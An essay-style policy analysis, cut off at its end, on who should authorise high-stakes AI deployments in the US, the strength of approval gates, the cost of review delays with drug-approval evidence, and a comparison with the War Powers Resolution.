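# Who should authorise high-stakes AI deployments, and what delay in consultation costs

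## What it means to authorise an AI deployment

Authorising an AI deployment means deciding that people may start using a particular model. The decision matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the abilities that make them useful can also make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software will help both people who want to fix them and people who want to use them to break in.

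In the United States in 2026, three parties took part in such decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back a model called Mythos over cybersecurity risks. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) took this as a reminder of how much depends on the discretion of a few executives. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to let national security agencies examine models before release. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter that led it to switch off Claude Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

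No federal statute settled which of them should decide. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that one question Congress might consider was whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require testing of some models before release. Several bipartisan bills would have imposed requirements, but none had become law by that November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

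An authorisation gate is a point that a deployment may not pass until a named person or body has agreed or a set time has run out. Proposals for gates are often vague about which event counts as the deployment and what happens if the named person or body never answers.

### Four kinds of deployment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment as releasing a system, whether as a standalone model, an application or a service. That definition excludes a developer's use of a model for serious work without releasing it. Defining deployment more widely, as putting a model to use, covers public release, limited release to chosen customers or partners, internal use by the developer, and use by a government. There are reasons to want a different authoriser for each.

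Public release exposes people to risk who have no contract with the developer and no way to refuse, which is the usual argument for involving someone outside the company in the decision. Release can also be hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw the weights (the numbers from which anyone can run a copy) after publishing them.

Authorising a limited release includes deciding who gets access. A company choosing alone has a reason to favour its best customers. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), participating developers would choose "trusted partners" together with the federal government. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive powerful models for their own defence.

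California's 2025 frontier-model statute, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by AGORA). The definition excludes making a model available to a third party mainly for testing.

Laws differ on whether a developer's internal use of its own AI system counts as deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or launch training runs, powers that no outside customer would get. SB 53 does not count in-house use as deployment, but it requires large developers to explain how they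 review a decision to use a model "extensively internally", and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, by default every three months. Kwon and Casper observe that the statute does not define "extensively". Under a federal bill they examined, regulators could enforce the rules only once a system had gone to outside users. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found several state laws and bills in which "deploy" means "use", which could cover a company's internal use. For the European Union, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) counts internal deployment among the most challenging questions that the Act raises.

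Better definitions would solve only part of the problem. A public release has a date, so approval can be required before it. Inside a company, as Kwon and Casper describe it, staff can retrain a model and connect it to other systems continuously, with no natural checkpoint. Outsiders also have none of the evidence available for a product on the market, such as users' reports and researchers' tests. An outside authoriser would therefore need standing access, or would have to rely on what the company chose to tell it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that even a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones may have made it inevitable.

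When a government uses a model, the executive branch is the customer, so if it also authorises the deployment, it approves its own purchase. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they can refuse unlawful orders, and that obedient AI systems working at the scale of whole departments would weaken that restraint. He wants Congress to approve the riskiest uses. State law is unlikely to substitute for that approval, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

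### Four strengths of gate

Approval gates differ in how much each side has to do. Inaction works against the side that has to act, and the default on silence determines whether the deployment can go ahead if the body consulted does not answer in time.

| Gate | Who has to act | If the body consulted stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The developer files or publishes a notice | The deployment proceeds |
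| Review | The developer hands over the model; the reviewer must then raise any objection | The deployment proceeds when the review window closes |
| Approve | The applicant must obtain a yes | The deployment stays blocked |
| Stop after the fact | The authority must find grounds and order, or seek, a halt | The deployment continues |

SB 53 is a notification rule. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, so the developer may lawfully do both at once. An official who objects to the report's contents must use some other power to act. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A notice-and-wait rule is somewhat stronger because the developer must also wait a set number of days,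 during which the body receiving the notice may object.

In a review, the outside body gets access to the model itself for a limited time. Executive Order 14409 sets a voluntary window of up to 30 days and expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service noted that such a scheme could miss risks if developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the window is too short. Hatheway makes a more basic objection, that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That seems slightly too strong, since a reviewer who finds a flaw can tell the developer, who may well fix it. But under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides whether to fix it.

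Requiring approval shifts the burden to whoever wants to deploy a system, because deployment is illegal until it is authorised. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a licensing and certification framework that clears products for development, production and marketing, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, Food and Drug Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The aviation agency certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of duplicates. O'Keefe's proposal for government use has the same default but gives the decision to Congress. The president would submit a detailed plan, and the use would remain illegal unless Congress passed a law allowing it or had already exempted that class of system.

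A regime can also become stricter in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how this could work for training runs, which come well before deployment. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually regulators might have to approve some runs before they began. The burden on applicants depends on the methods available for building safety cases, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls "nascent" for frontier AI. If nobody yet knows what a convincing case looks like, an approval requirement may delay models for longer than its designers intended.

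To stop a model after release, the government has to act, but how much it has to do varies widely. An emergency stop is a power to halt a deployment at once, with review afterwards. The June letter on Fable 5 worked this way, so Anthropic had to comply first and argue later. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has since circulated, under which the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model and no other federal agency could suspend one. A slow dispute hurts the company under an emergency stop, whereas under the draft bill it would hurt the government.

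### Who might stand at the gate

Company executives know the model best. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that leading developers often know more than their customers about how to evaluate a model, how its abilities grow with scale and which signs point to catastrophic risk, and that they can respond before a dangerous ability spreads. They know less about the local rules, contracts and approval requirements that apply where someone will use the model. Their standard weakness is that they lose money if they delay the product they are judging. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, so even a conscientious executive has an argument for going ahead.

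The executive branch can act quickly and draw on classified information. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models count as covered frontier models. President Trump argued bluntly for executive judgement in a post that The Straits Times quoted in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The usual objection is that officials who can act quickly on secret grounds can also act arbitrarily, and outsiders can check little of what they do. The government had not made the Fable 5 order public when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

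An independent regulator would bring expertise and staff who stay on when governments change. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. The nearest American counterpart for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements. Hatheway writes that the current administration reorganised it, which suggests that a regulator's continuity depends more on its legal footing than on what it regulates. Regulators also commonly depend on the industry for people and evidence, which is a weakness. By Hatheway's figures, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power.

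Legislatures can give the public's consent, and they argue in the open. That matters when 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a September poll cited in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026). But legislatures are slow. According to The Straits Times, responsibility for AI is scattered across committees that rarely move together, and in December AP still found no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain. Even a majority may not be enough. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

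A country can choose more than one of them. Before a rocket launch, in an example from Rosenbacke and colleagues, controllers poll every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. For AI, they argue, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them, so independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Giving each party a veto would connect them. Each added veto makes the release of a bad model less likely, but it also raises the chance that a good model is blocked.

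### Wrongful release and wrongful hold

An authoriser makes a wrongful release by releasing a model that should have been held back, and a wrongful hold by holding back one that should have been released. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention, in passing, the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. If he operates on someone too frail to survive, that is like a wrongful release, and the death counts in his figures. The equivalent of a wrongful hold would be to turn away someone the operation would have saved, whose death would not appear in his figures.

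AI has the same imbalance. If a newly released model helps an attacker into a hospital's network, investigators can identify the incident, the victim and the model. If officials hold back a model that would have found the flaw first, the hospital keeps running the faulty software, and when someone breaks in, nobody is likely to trace the damage to the decision to hold the model back. An authoriser who is held responsible only for visible harm will therefore lean towards holding models back, while one who profits from sales will lean towards releasing them.

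The default when the authorising body doesn't respond matters because it determines whether a busy or deadlocked body errs by releasing systems or by holding them. Under review, a system is released if nobody reads its file, while under approval it is held.

### Time spent learning and time spent waiting

People who complain that oversight is slow often fail to distinguish review time from consultation delay. Review time is spent learning about the model by testing what it can do, trying to defeat its safeguards, and reading the results. Consultation delay is the time a decision waits for someone's advice or consent beyond what the review requires. A careful company would need review time even if it made the decision alone.

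Suppose testing takes six weeks and consultation takes three. If the consultation starts when testing ends, the decision comes after nine weeks, three of which are consultation delay. If it starts four weeks into the testing, the decision comes after seven weeks and the delay falls to one. In general, if testing lasts *L* weeks and a consultation of *C* weeks begins *s* weeks into it, the delay is *s* + *C* − *L*, or zero if that number is negative.

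How much delay consultation causes thus depends largely on when it starts. Under O'Keefe's scheme it could start early, since agencies would brief the relevant committees during development and ask them which tests to run. Starting early can only reduce the delay so far, because people consulted before the results are in have less to judge. An emergency stop reverses the order, putting the deployment on hold before much of the evidence is gathered.

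Elapsed time alone doesn't distinguish review from delay, because an agency could spend thirty days examining a model or leave the file in a queue for just as long. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures, the time taken to build and the time taken to check. Time spent waiting for consent would have to be reported as a third figure.

People compare AI deployment with war because in both, one official can act fast on secret information while a slower body debates in public and claims the right to decide. Michael Glennon, who worked for the Senate as a young lawyer in the years of the War Powers Resolution, told Tufts Now (2026) that the central question is still largely who decides when the country goes to war. The burden of acting can shift in war as well. An interview with Jeh Johnson in Executive Functions describes how "the burden of inertia flips" when a president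 with a large standing army can start the fighting and leave Congress to find a way to stop it.

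## What a delay costs: the calculation and the record of drug approval

No matter who authorises a deployment, a finished model goes unused while they decide. The wait is worthwhile if it is likely enough to prevent a serious enough harm. The calculation is simple, but nobody has reliable figures for AI. American drug regulators have faced a similar choice since the 1960s, and economists have estimated the money and years of life lost to their delays.

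### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a review holds up a release by *d* days. On each of those days people go without a benefit worth *B*, so the wait costs them *B* × *d*. Rivals may also gain ground, at a cost of *R*. In return, there is a chance *q* that the review catches a serious flaw and stops it from doing harm, which averts a loss of *L*. The review pays if

*q* × *L* > *B* × *d* + *R*

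Dividing the right-hand side by *L* gives the break-even chance, the value that *q* must exceed for the review to be worth its cost.

Take an invented example. A model would bring people $20 million of benefit a day, a serious flaw in it would cause $50 billion of damage, and rivals would gain nothing from the wait. A 30-day review costs $600 million, which is 1.2 percent of $50 billion, so it pays if it has more than a 1.2 percent chance of averting the damage. The break-even chance is 0.56 percent for 14 days and 3.6 percent for 90 days. (All three lengths came up in the making of Executive Order 14409.)

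These percentages are harder to reach than they look, because a review averts something only if the model has a serious flaw, the reviewers find it, and somebody then fixes it or holds the model back. If one model in twenty has such a flaw, reviewers find half of them, and developers act on four findings out of five, *q* is 2 percent. That would justify a 30-day review but not a 90-day one. If developers ignored every finding, *q* would be zero and even a one-day review would not be justified.

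People will also disagree about *R*. In the invented example, losing $1 billion to rivals would raise the break-even chance for a 30-day wait from 1.2 to 3.2 percent. A company would count every sale it lost, but a government has less reason to, because a sale that moves from one domestic firm to another leaves the country about as well off. The government might still worry that waiting would let a foreign or careless developer take the lead.

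False alarms also add to the cost of a review. If there is a 10 percent chance that reviewers mistake a safe model for a dangerous one and hold it for another 60 days, the average cost rises by $120 million, and the break-even chance for a 30-day review rises to 1.44 percent.

### How length and timing change the sum

Reviewers find the obvious flaws first, so a longer review raises *q*, but each extra day raises it by less. Suppose that an endless review would avert a disaster for 4 percent of models, and that every 14 days of review closes half of the remaining gap to that 4 percent. The other figures are the same as before, and all the figures are still invented.

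| Length of review | Break-even chance | Chance of averting the damage | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.56% | 2.0% | $0.72 billion |
| 30 days | 1.2% | 3.1% | $0.95 billion |
| 90 days | 3.6% | 4.0% | $0.18 billion |

All three reviews avert more expected damage than they cost, but the best length is about 32 days. Each day of review costs $20 million, and after about day 32 another day averts less than that in expected damage. Showing that a 90-day review does more good than harm therefore doesn't show that it should last 90 days, because the last 58 days cost about $770 million more than the damage they avert.

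Review doesn't delay a release if outsiders test the model while the developer is still training it. A limited release during review reduces the cost of waiting. If the first customers account for 40 percent of the benefit, each day of waiting costs $12 million instead of $20 million, and the break-even chance for 30 days falls to 0.72 percent. But a limited release also carries part of the danger, particularly if one of those customers leaks access.

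A wait of unknown length usually costs more than a known one with the same average. For example, a developer that will lose a $1 billion contract if its model arrives more than 45 days late would keep the contract under a fixed 30-day review. If the review were equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, the average would still be 30, but the developer would have a 50% chance of losing the contract. The expected cost would rise from $600 million to $1.1 billion if the contract's full value counts as a loss. Uncertainty also makes it harder for customers to plan their own work. It is easier to justify when a review takes longer because tests keep revealing problems, since the extra days then go to the models that need them.

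A review before release is also worth more when people cannot undo the release. If a developer can switch off a flawed model in time to prevent half of the damage, the review averts only the other half. In the example, *L* then falls to $25 billion, and the break-even chance for 30 days doubles to 2.4 percent. Nobody can recall published weights, so for those *L* stays at $50 billion. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that research and development is also irreversible, since people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how. Delaying an irreversible step preserves the option of not taking it.

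### Thirty days of AI progress

AI changes more in a month than most industries do. One measure of this change is a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *d*/*D* during a wait of *d* days.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8 percent in 14 days, 19 percent in 30 days and 67 percent in 90 days. If it doubles every seven months, it grows only 10 percent in 30 days. A developer would fall this far behind if it stopped all work while its rivals carried on. It would fall less far behind if it delayed only a release, because it could keep training its next model.

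A second way to measure the effect of a delay is to compare it with the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If they trail the best closed models by six months, defenders have that long to use a closed model to repair their systems before attackers have an equally good one that nobody can switch off. A 30-day review that gives defenders no access uses up a sixth of that time, and a 90-day review uses up half. Giving defenders access during the review avoids most of that loss.

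### Economic models of waiting

Economists have studied much longer delays, usually to a technology as a whole. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

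A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain per year is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being stuck

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. This has the same form as the sum for a single review, with a yearly benefit on one side and a probability times a loss on the other. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 percent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector has even odds of being stuck. Multiplied together, that is half a percent a year. The damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. After 20 quiet years, *μ* has fallen to about 8 percent.

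The best policy in their example is to adopt the new technology very slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. One reason the better technology spreads more slowly is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that with faster growth, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. The result reverses when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

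The assumption that matters most for AI releases is that people learn about the danger just from the passage of time, however few sectors have adopted the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn very little by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first, which resembles a limited release. They also find that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, which supports giving someone outside the company a say. One remedy they consider is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the other sectors decide for themselves. Such a rule would apply to uses of a model rather than to the model itself.

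Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI might cause human extinction. In the simplest version, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises growth to a constant rate but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The planner should stop when the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life (measured in years of consumption) equals the growth rate. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so the value of a year of life rises until it is time to stop.

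How long the planner runs the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth a year at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times today's annual consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent.

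Houlden extended Jones's work in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to cover pauses, and reported in August 2025 that the code for calculating the best length of pause had contained an error. Once corrected, the calculation showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases. These calculations are too fragile to set a review window by, but they show which assumptions people should debate.

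In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches conclusions that favour speed much more. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those numbers, launching at once gives people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

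Waiting can still make sense if safety research is reducing the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting one year cuts it by 2 percentage points. During that year about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, and each of them had an 80 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, so the loss is also 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so Bostrom's best delay is only about eight months. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay rises to 2.6 years, because waiting achieves more. If it cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, the best delay falls to 1.3 years, because the work is soon done. The productivity of safety research is also the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines: Pacing AI under Uncertain Safety Productivity* (2026).

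Bostrom's more detailed version is closer to a review before release. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after a powerful system exists, when researchers can examine the system itself, and to slow down later. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before deploying it. He also adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. With these tests, the developer does better to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing than to fix a launch date in advance. The uncertain length of this kind of delay is worth accepting. Bostrom cautions that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers will act on the results, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

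Bostrom's conclusions rest on counting only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent should accept far less risk and wait longer. Bostrom told readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that counting only the living was not the stance he would endorse all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for faster AI in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation also has little bearing on an ordinary release, because nearly all the benefit in it comes from ending ageing, which a 30-day hold on a somewhat better coding model would not delay.

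### The record of drug approval

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared what consumers saved by not buying useless drugs with what they lost when useful drugs never reached them. He measured both as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it, and used experts' evaluations to judge how good the drugs were. He found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

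Peltzman also considered rare, extreme cases. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), he argued that two more years of testing might avert a disaster like thalidomide, a benefit of about $100 million, but were at least as likely to delay a breakthrough like the tuberculosis drug streptomycin, at a cost of about $1 billion. Reason, a libertarian magazine, liked the result, but the FDA's supporters did not. Senator Gaylord Nelson called hearings where, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a series of officials attacked the study.

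It is harder to tell how much of the loss came from the law. Far fewer new drugs reached the American market in the late 1960s than a decade earlier, but companies might have been running out of good ideas anyway. Other economists later used the British drug industry as a control to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. AI has no such control, since the leading models come from a few companies that sell them in many countries at once.

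Thirty years after the 1962 law, Congress tried to speed up drug review. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency accepts targets for how quickly it reviews applications. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used sales figures, review times and market withdrawals to estimate the acts' effects. They estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000.

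The upper limit on harm is deliberately high. Philipson and colleagues attributed every safety withdrawal since the acts took effect to the acts themselves, and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even with the least favourable pair of figures, the gains are two and a half times the harm. But the years of life gained are converted from economic estimates, not based on a count of patients who lived longer. A related calculation by Philipson and Sun gives less reason for confidence. They put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the greatest possible safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so in the worst case the two nearly cancel.

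Deadlines may also have changed how the FDA decided. It aimed to settle 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved at other times, and found that the first group later had more safety problems. The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted some errors, said the agency's own records had errors too, and published new figures. In those figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of drugs approved at other times.

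Across 88 drugs, that difference amounts to about nine. Rushed officials may have missed things, but difficult applications might also be more likely to take until the deadline, and some of those drugs would have caused trouble however long the FDA took. The finding is compatible with Philipson's, since faster review could have helped patients overall even if officials made worse decisions in the last weeks before a deadline. No law forced the FDA to meet its targets, so it could let a deadline pass and keep the drug off the market. If an AI model goes on sale when the review window closes, its reviewer does not have that option and could face more pressure in the last days.

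A regulator's strictness depends on how much evidence it demands as well as how fast it decides. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much evidence it should demand for different diseases. By convention, a drug with no effect should have only a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. Lowering this threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but, in a trial of the same size, blocks more useful ones. Isakov and colleagues used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from both mistakes, and looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, that threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the conventional threshold was too lenient.

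In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) add that the conventional values came from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding a cure. They also argue that a drug meant for 100,000 people should face a larger trial than one meant for 10,000. For AI, that would mean a light check for a model going to a few hospitals already under attack and a heavier one for the same model going to everybody. A single window for all frontier models would be too long for some and too short for others, just as a single threshold is too strict for some cancer drugs and too lenient for others.

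The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast approval can be when delay is obviously harmful. The FDA authorised the first one, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020, three weeks after the companies applied. Moderna's took 18 days. *Peltzman Revisited* calls the net benefits of accelerated approval that year unprecedented, because the vaccines helped the wider economy as well as people's health. The review periods proposed for AI are similar in length, but the FDA was checking evidence that already existed, from trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. An outside reviewer who first sees a model 30 days before release may have to produce much of the evidence as well as check it.

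### Where drugs are a poor guide to AI

In a drug trial, researchers count how many patients recover in each group, and a statistician can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce the difference. Testers can count a model's failures too, but the failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in testing. If a model gets through 3,000 test conversations without a serious failure, testers can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in a thousand conversations. At close to that rate, a model that holds ten million conversations a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. Attackers increase the risk because they search for a request that makes the model fail, and a random sample of requests will probably miss it.

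Harm from a drug also stays mostly with the patients who take it. One patient's bad reaction does not cause another's, so doctors can report the early cases and the regulator can withdraw the drug before it hurts many others. If an AI model has a flaw, every copy has it, and an attacker who finds a way to exploit it can tell thousands of others the same day. Philipson and colleagues could calculate an upper limit on the harm from faster review because withdrawn drugs leave the market. Nobody can calculate a limit that way for a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

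A patient who takes an experimental cancer drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, so leniency seems reasonable when the patient is dying. When a company releases a model that can break into computer systems, its customers get the benefit, but much of the risk falls on people who have never used the model. Their losses belong in *L*, but they can't be estimated from sales figures, and AI has no equivalent of the disease statistics that Isakov and colleagues relied on.

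Delay also reduces the usefulness of an AI model more than that of a drug. A useful drug that arrives 19 months late, after the FDA's average review in 2001, can still treat patients for decades. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, the best models at the end of such a review would handle tasks about 27 times as long as when it began, and hardly anyone would want the newly approved model.

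## War powers: who decides, and how long consultation has taken

The US Constitution divides the power to go to war between Congress and the president, whereas American drug law lets one agency decide whether to approve a drug. Congress declares war, under the Declare War Clause, and raises and pays for the armed forces. The president commands those forces and may use them to repel a sudden attack without asking anyone. If Congress does nothing, the country is supposed to stay at peace.

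Presidents have often reversed that default by starting to fight without a vote. Congress tried to restore it in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to consult Congress, report to it and end unauthorised hostilities after a set time. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has tested most of that law.

### The case for speed and the case for delay

The Articles of Confederation, which were in force when the Constitution was written in 1787, barred a state from going to war without the consent of Congress unless the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay" (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*).

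An early draft of the Constitution gave Congress the power to "make" war. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina objected that the legislature was too slow and would meet only once a year, according to the notes in Teaching American History's *Friday, August 17*. He wanted the Senate to decide. Pierce Butler, also of South Carolina, preferred the president, who he thought would not make war unless the nation supported it, but nobody else agreed. *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* describes how James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed changing "make" to "declare", which would leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. The change first failed by four states to five and then passed by eight to one, according to the convention's journal in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*.

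Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for speed the following year in Federalist 70, one of a series of newspaper essays defending the Constitution. He wrote that one person can decide quickly, keep a secret and change plans when the facts change, while a group has to meet and reach agreement, and any member may leak. Hamilton also argued that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible, because people who share a decision can blame each other and voters cannot tell whom to punish.

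Hamilton was arguing for a single president over an executive council, though, not for a president's right to start wars. In Federalist 69 he wrote that the president would only command the forces, while the British king could also declare war. In Federalist 70 he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature are more often harmful than useful. Modern presidents have stretched his argument by defining defence more broadly. Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional* reports that, after the first strikes on Iran in 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Israel had been about to attack and Iran would then immediately have come after the United States. If that counts as repelling an attack, a president can nearly always find a reason not to wait for Congress.

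Madison argued for a collective decision because he thought the executive was the branch most prone to war. War gives a president armies to command, money to spend, jobs to hand out and a chance of glory, so Madison thought the executive should not judge whether it was necessary. A legislature's slowness is useful because it gives people time to challenge the evidence, and a majority that has voted for a war is more likely to keep paying for it. George Mason told the convention that he was for "clogging rather than facilitating war". Oliver Ellsworth said that it should be easier to get out of a war than into one.

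Both sides accepted that the president could act alone against a sudden attack. They disagreed about whether the president could act alone in other cases, and the answer depends on how often a president has no time to ask Congress when the country has not been attacked.

### What the War Powers Resolution requires

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. Section 2(c) lists three situations in which the president may send forces into hostilities: after a declaration of war, with specific statutory authorisation, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces (GovInfo, *War Powers Resolution*, 2020).

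Section 3 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. The House committee that worked on the bill intended members to advise him while the decision was still open. But the section sets no minimum period for consultation, doesn't specify which members he must consult, and doesn't require him to follow their advice. A president could phone a few congressional leaders shortly before the first strike and plausibly claim to have complied.

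Section 4 requires a written report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. It also requires reports on some other deployments, such as sending troops equipped for combat into a foreign country. Section 5(b) applies only to actual or imminent hostilities, and requires the president to stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress has authorised the operation. The 60 days run from when the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier, so fighting can last 62 days. If the president certifies that the troops need more time to withdraw safely, he can have up to 30 more days.

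Tess Bridgeman, a war powers lawyer, described the 60-day clock as a backstop in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. In her view, President Trump should have asked Congress by 28 February, the day the war with Iran began. The clock only limits how long a president can continue after failing to ask, so it does not give permission to fight for 60 days.

Section 5(c) originally let Congress end hostilities sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not override the executive by a vote that bypassed the president, and most lawyers think the ruling also defeats section 5(c). Congress then created a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but which the president can veto. If every member votes, 34 senators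 or 146 representatives can sustain a veto. A president with the support of just over a third of one chamber can therefore continue a war that would have needed a majority in both chambers to authorise. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls this a complete inversion of the constitutional framework.

The 60-day clock matters so much because it doesn't require Congress to do anything. If Congress stays silent, the fighting is supposed to stop.

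### How presidents avoided the clock

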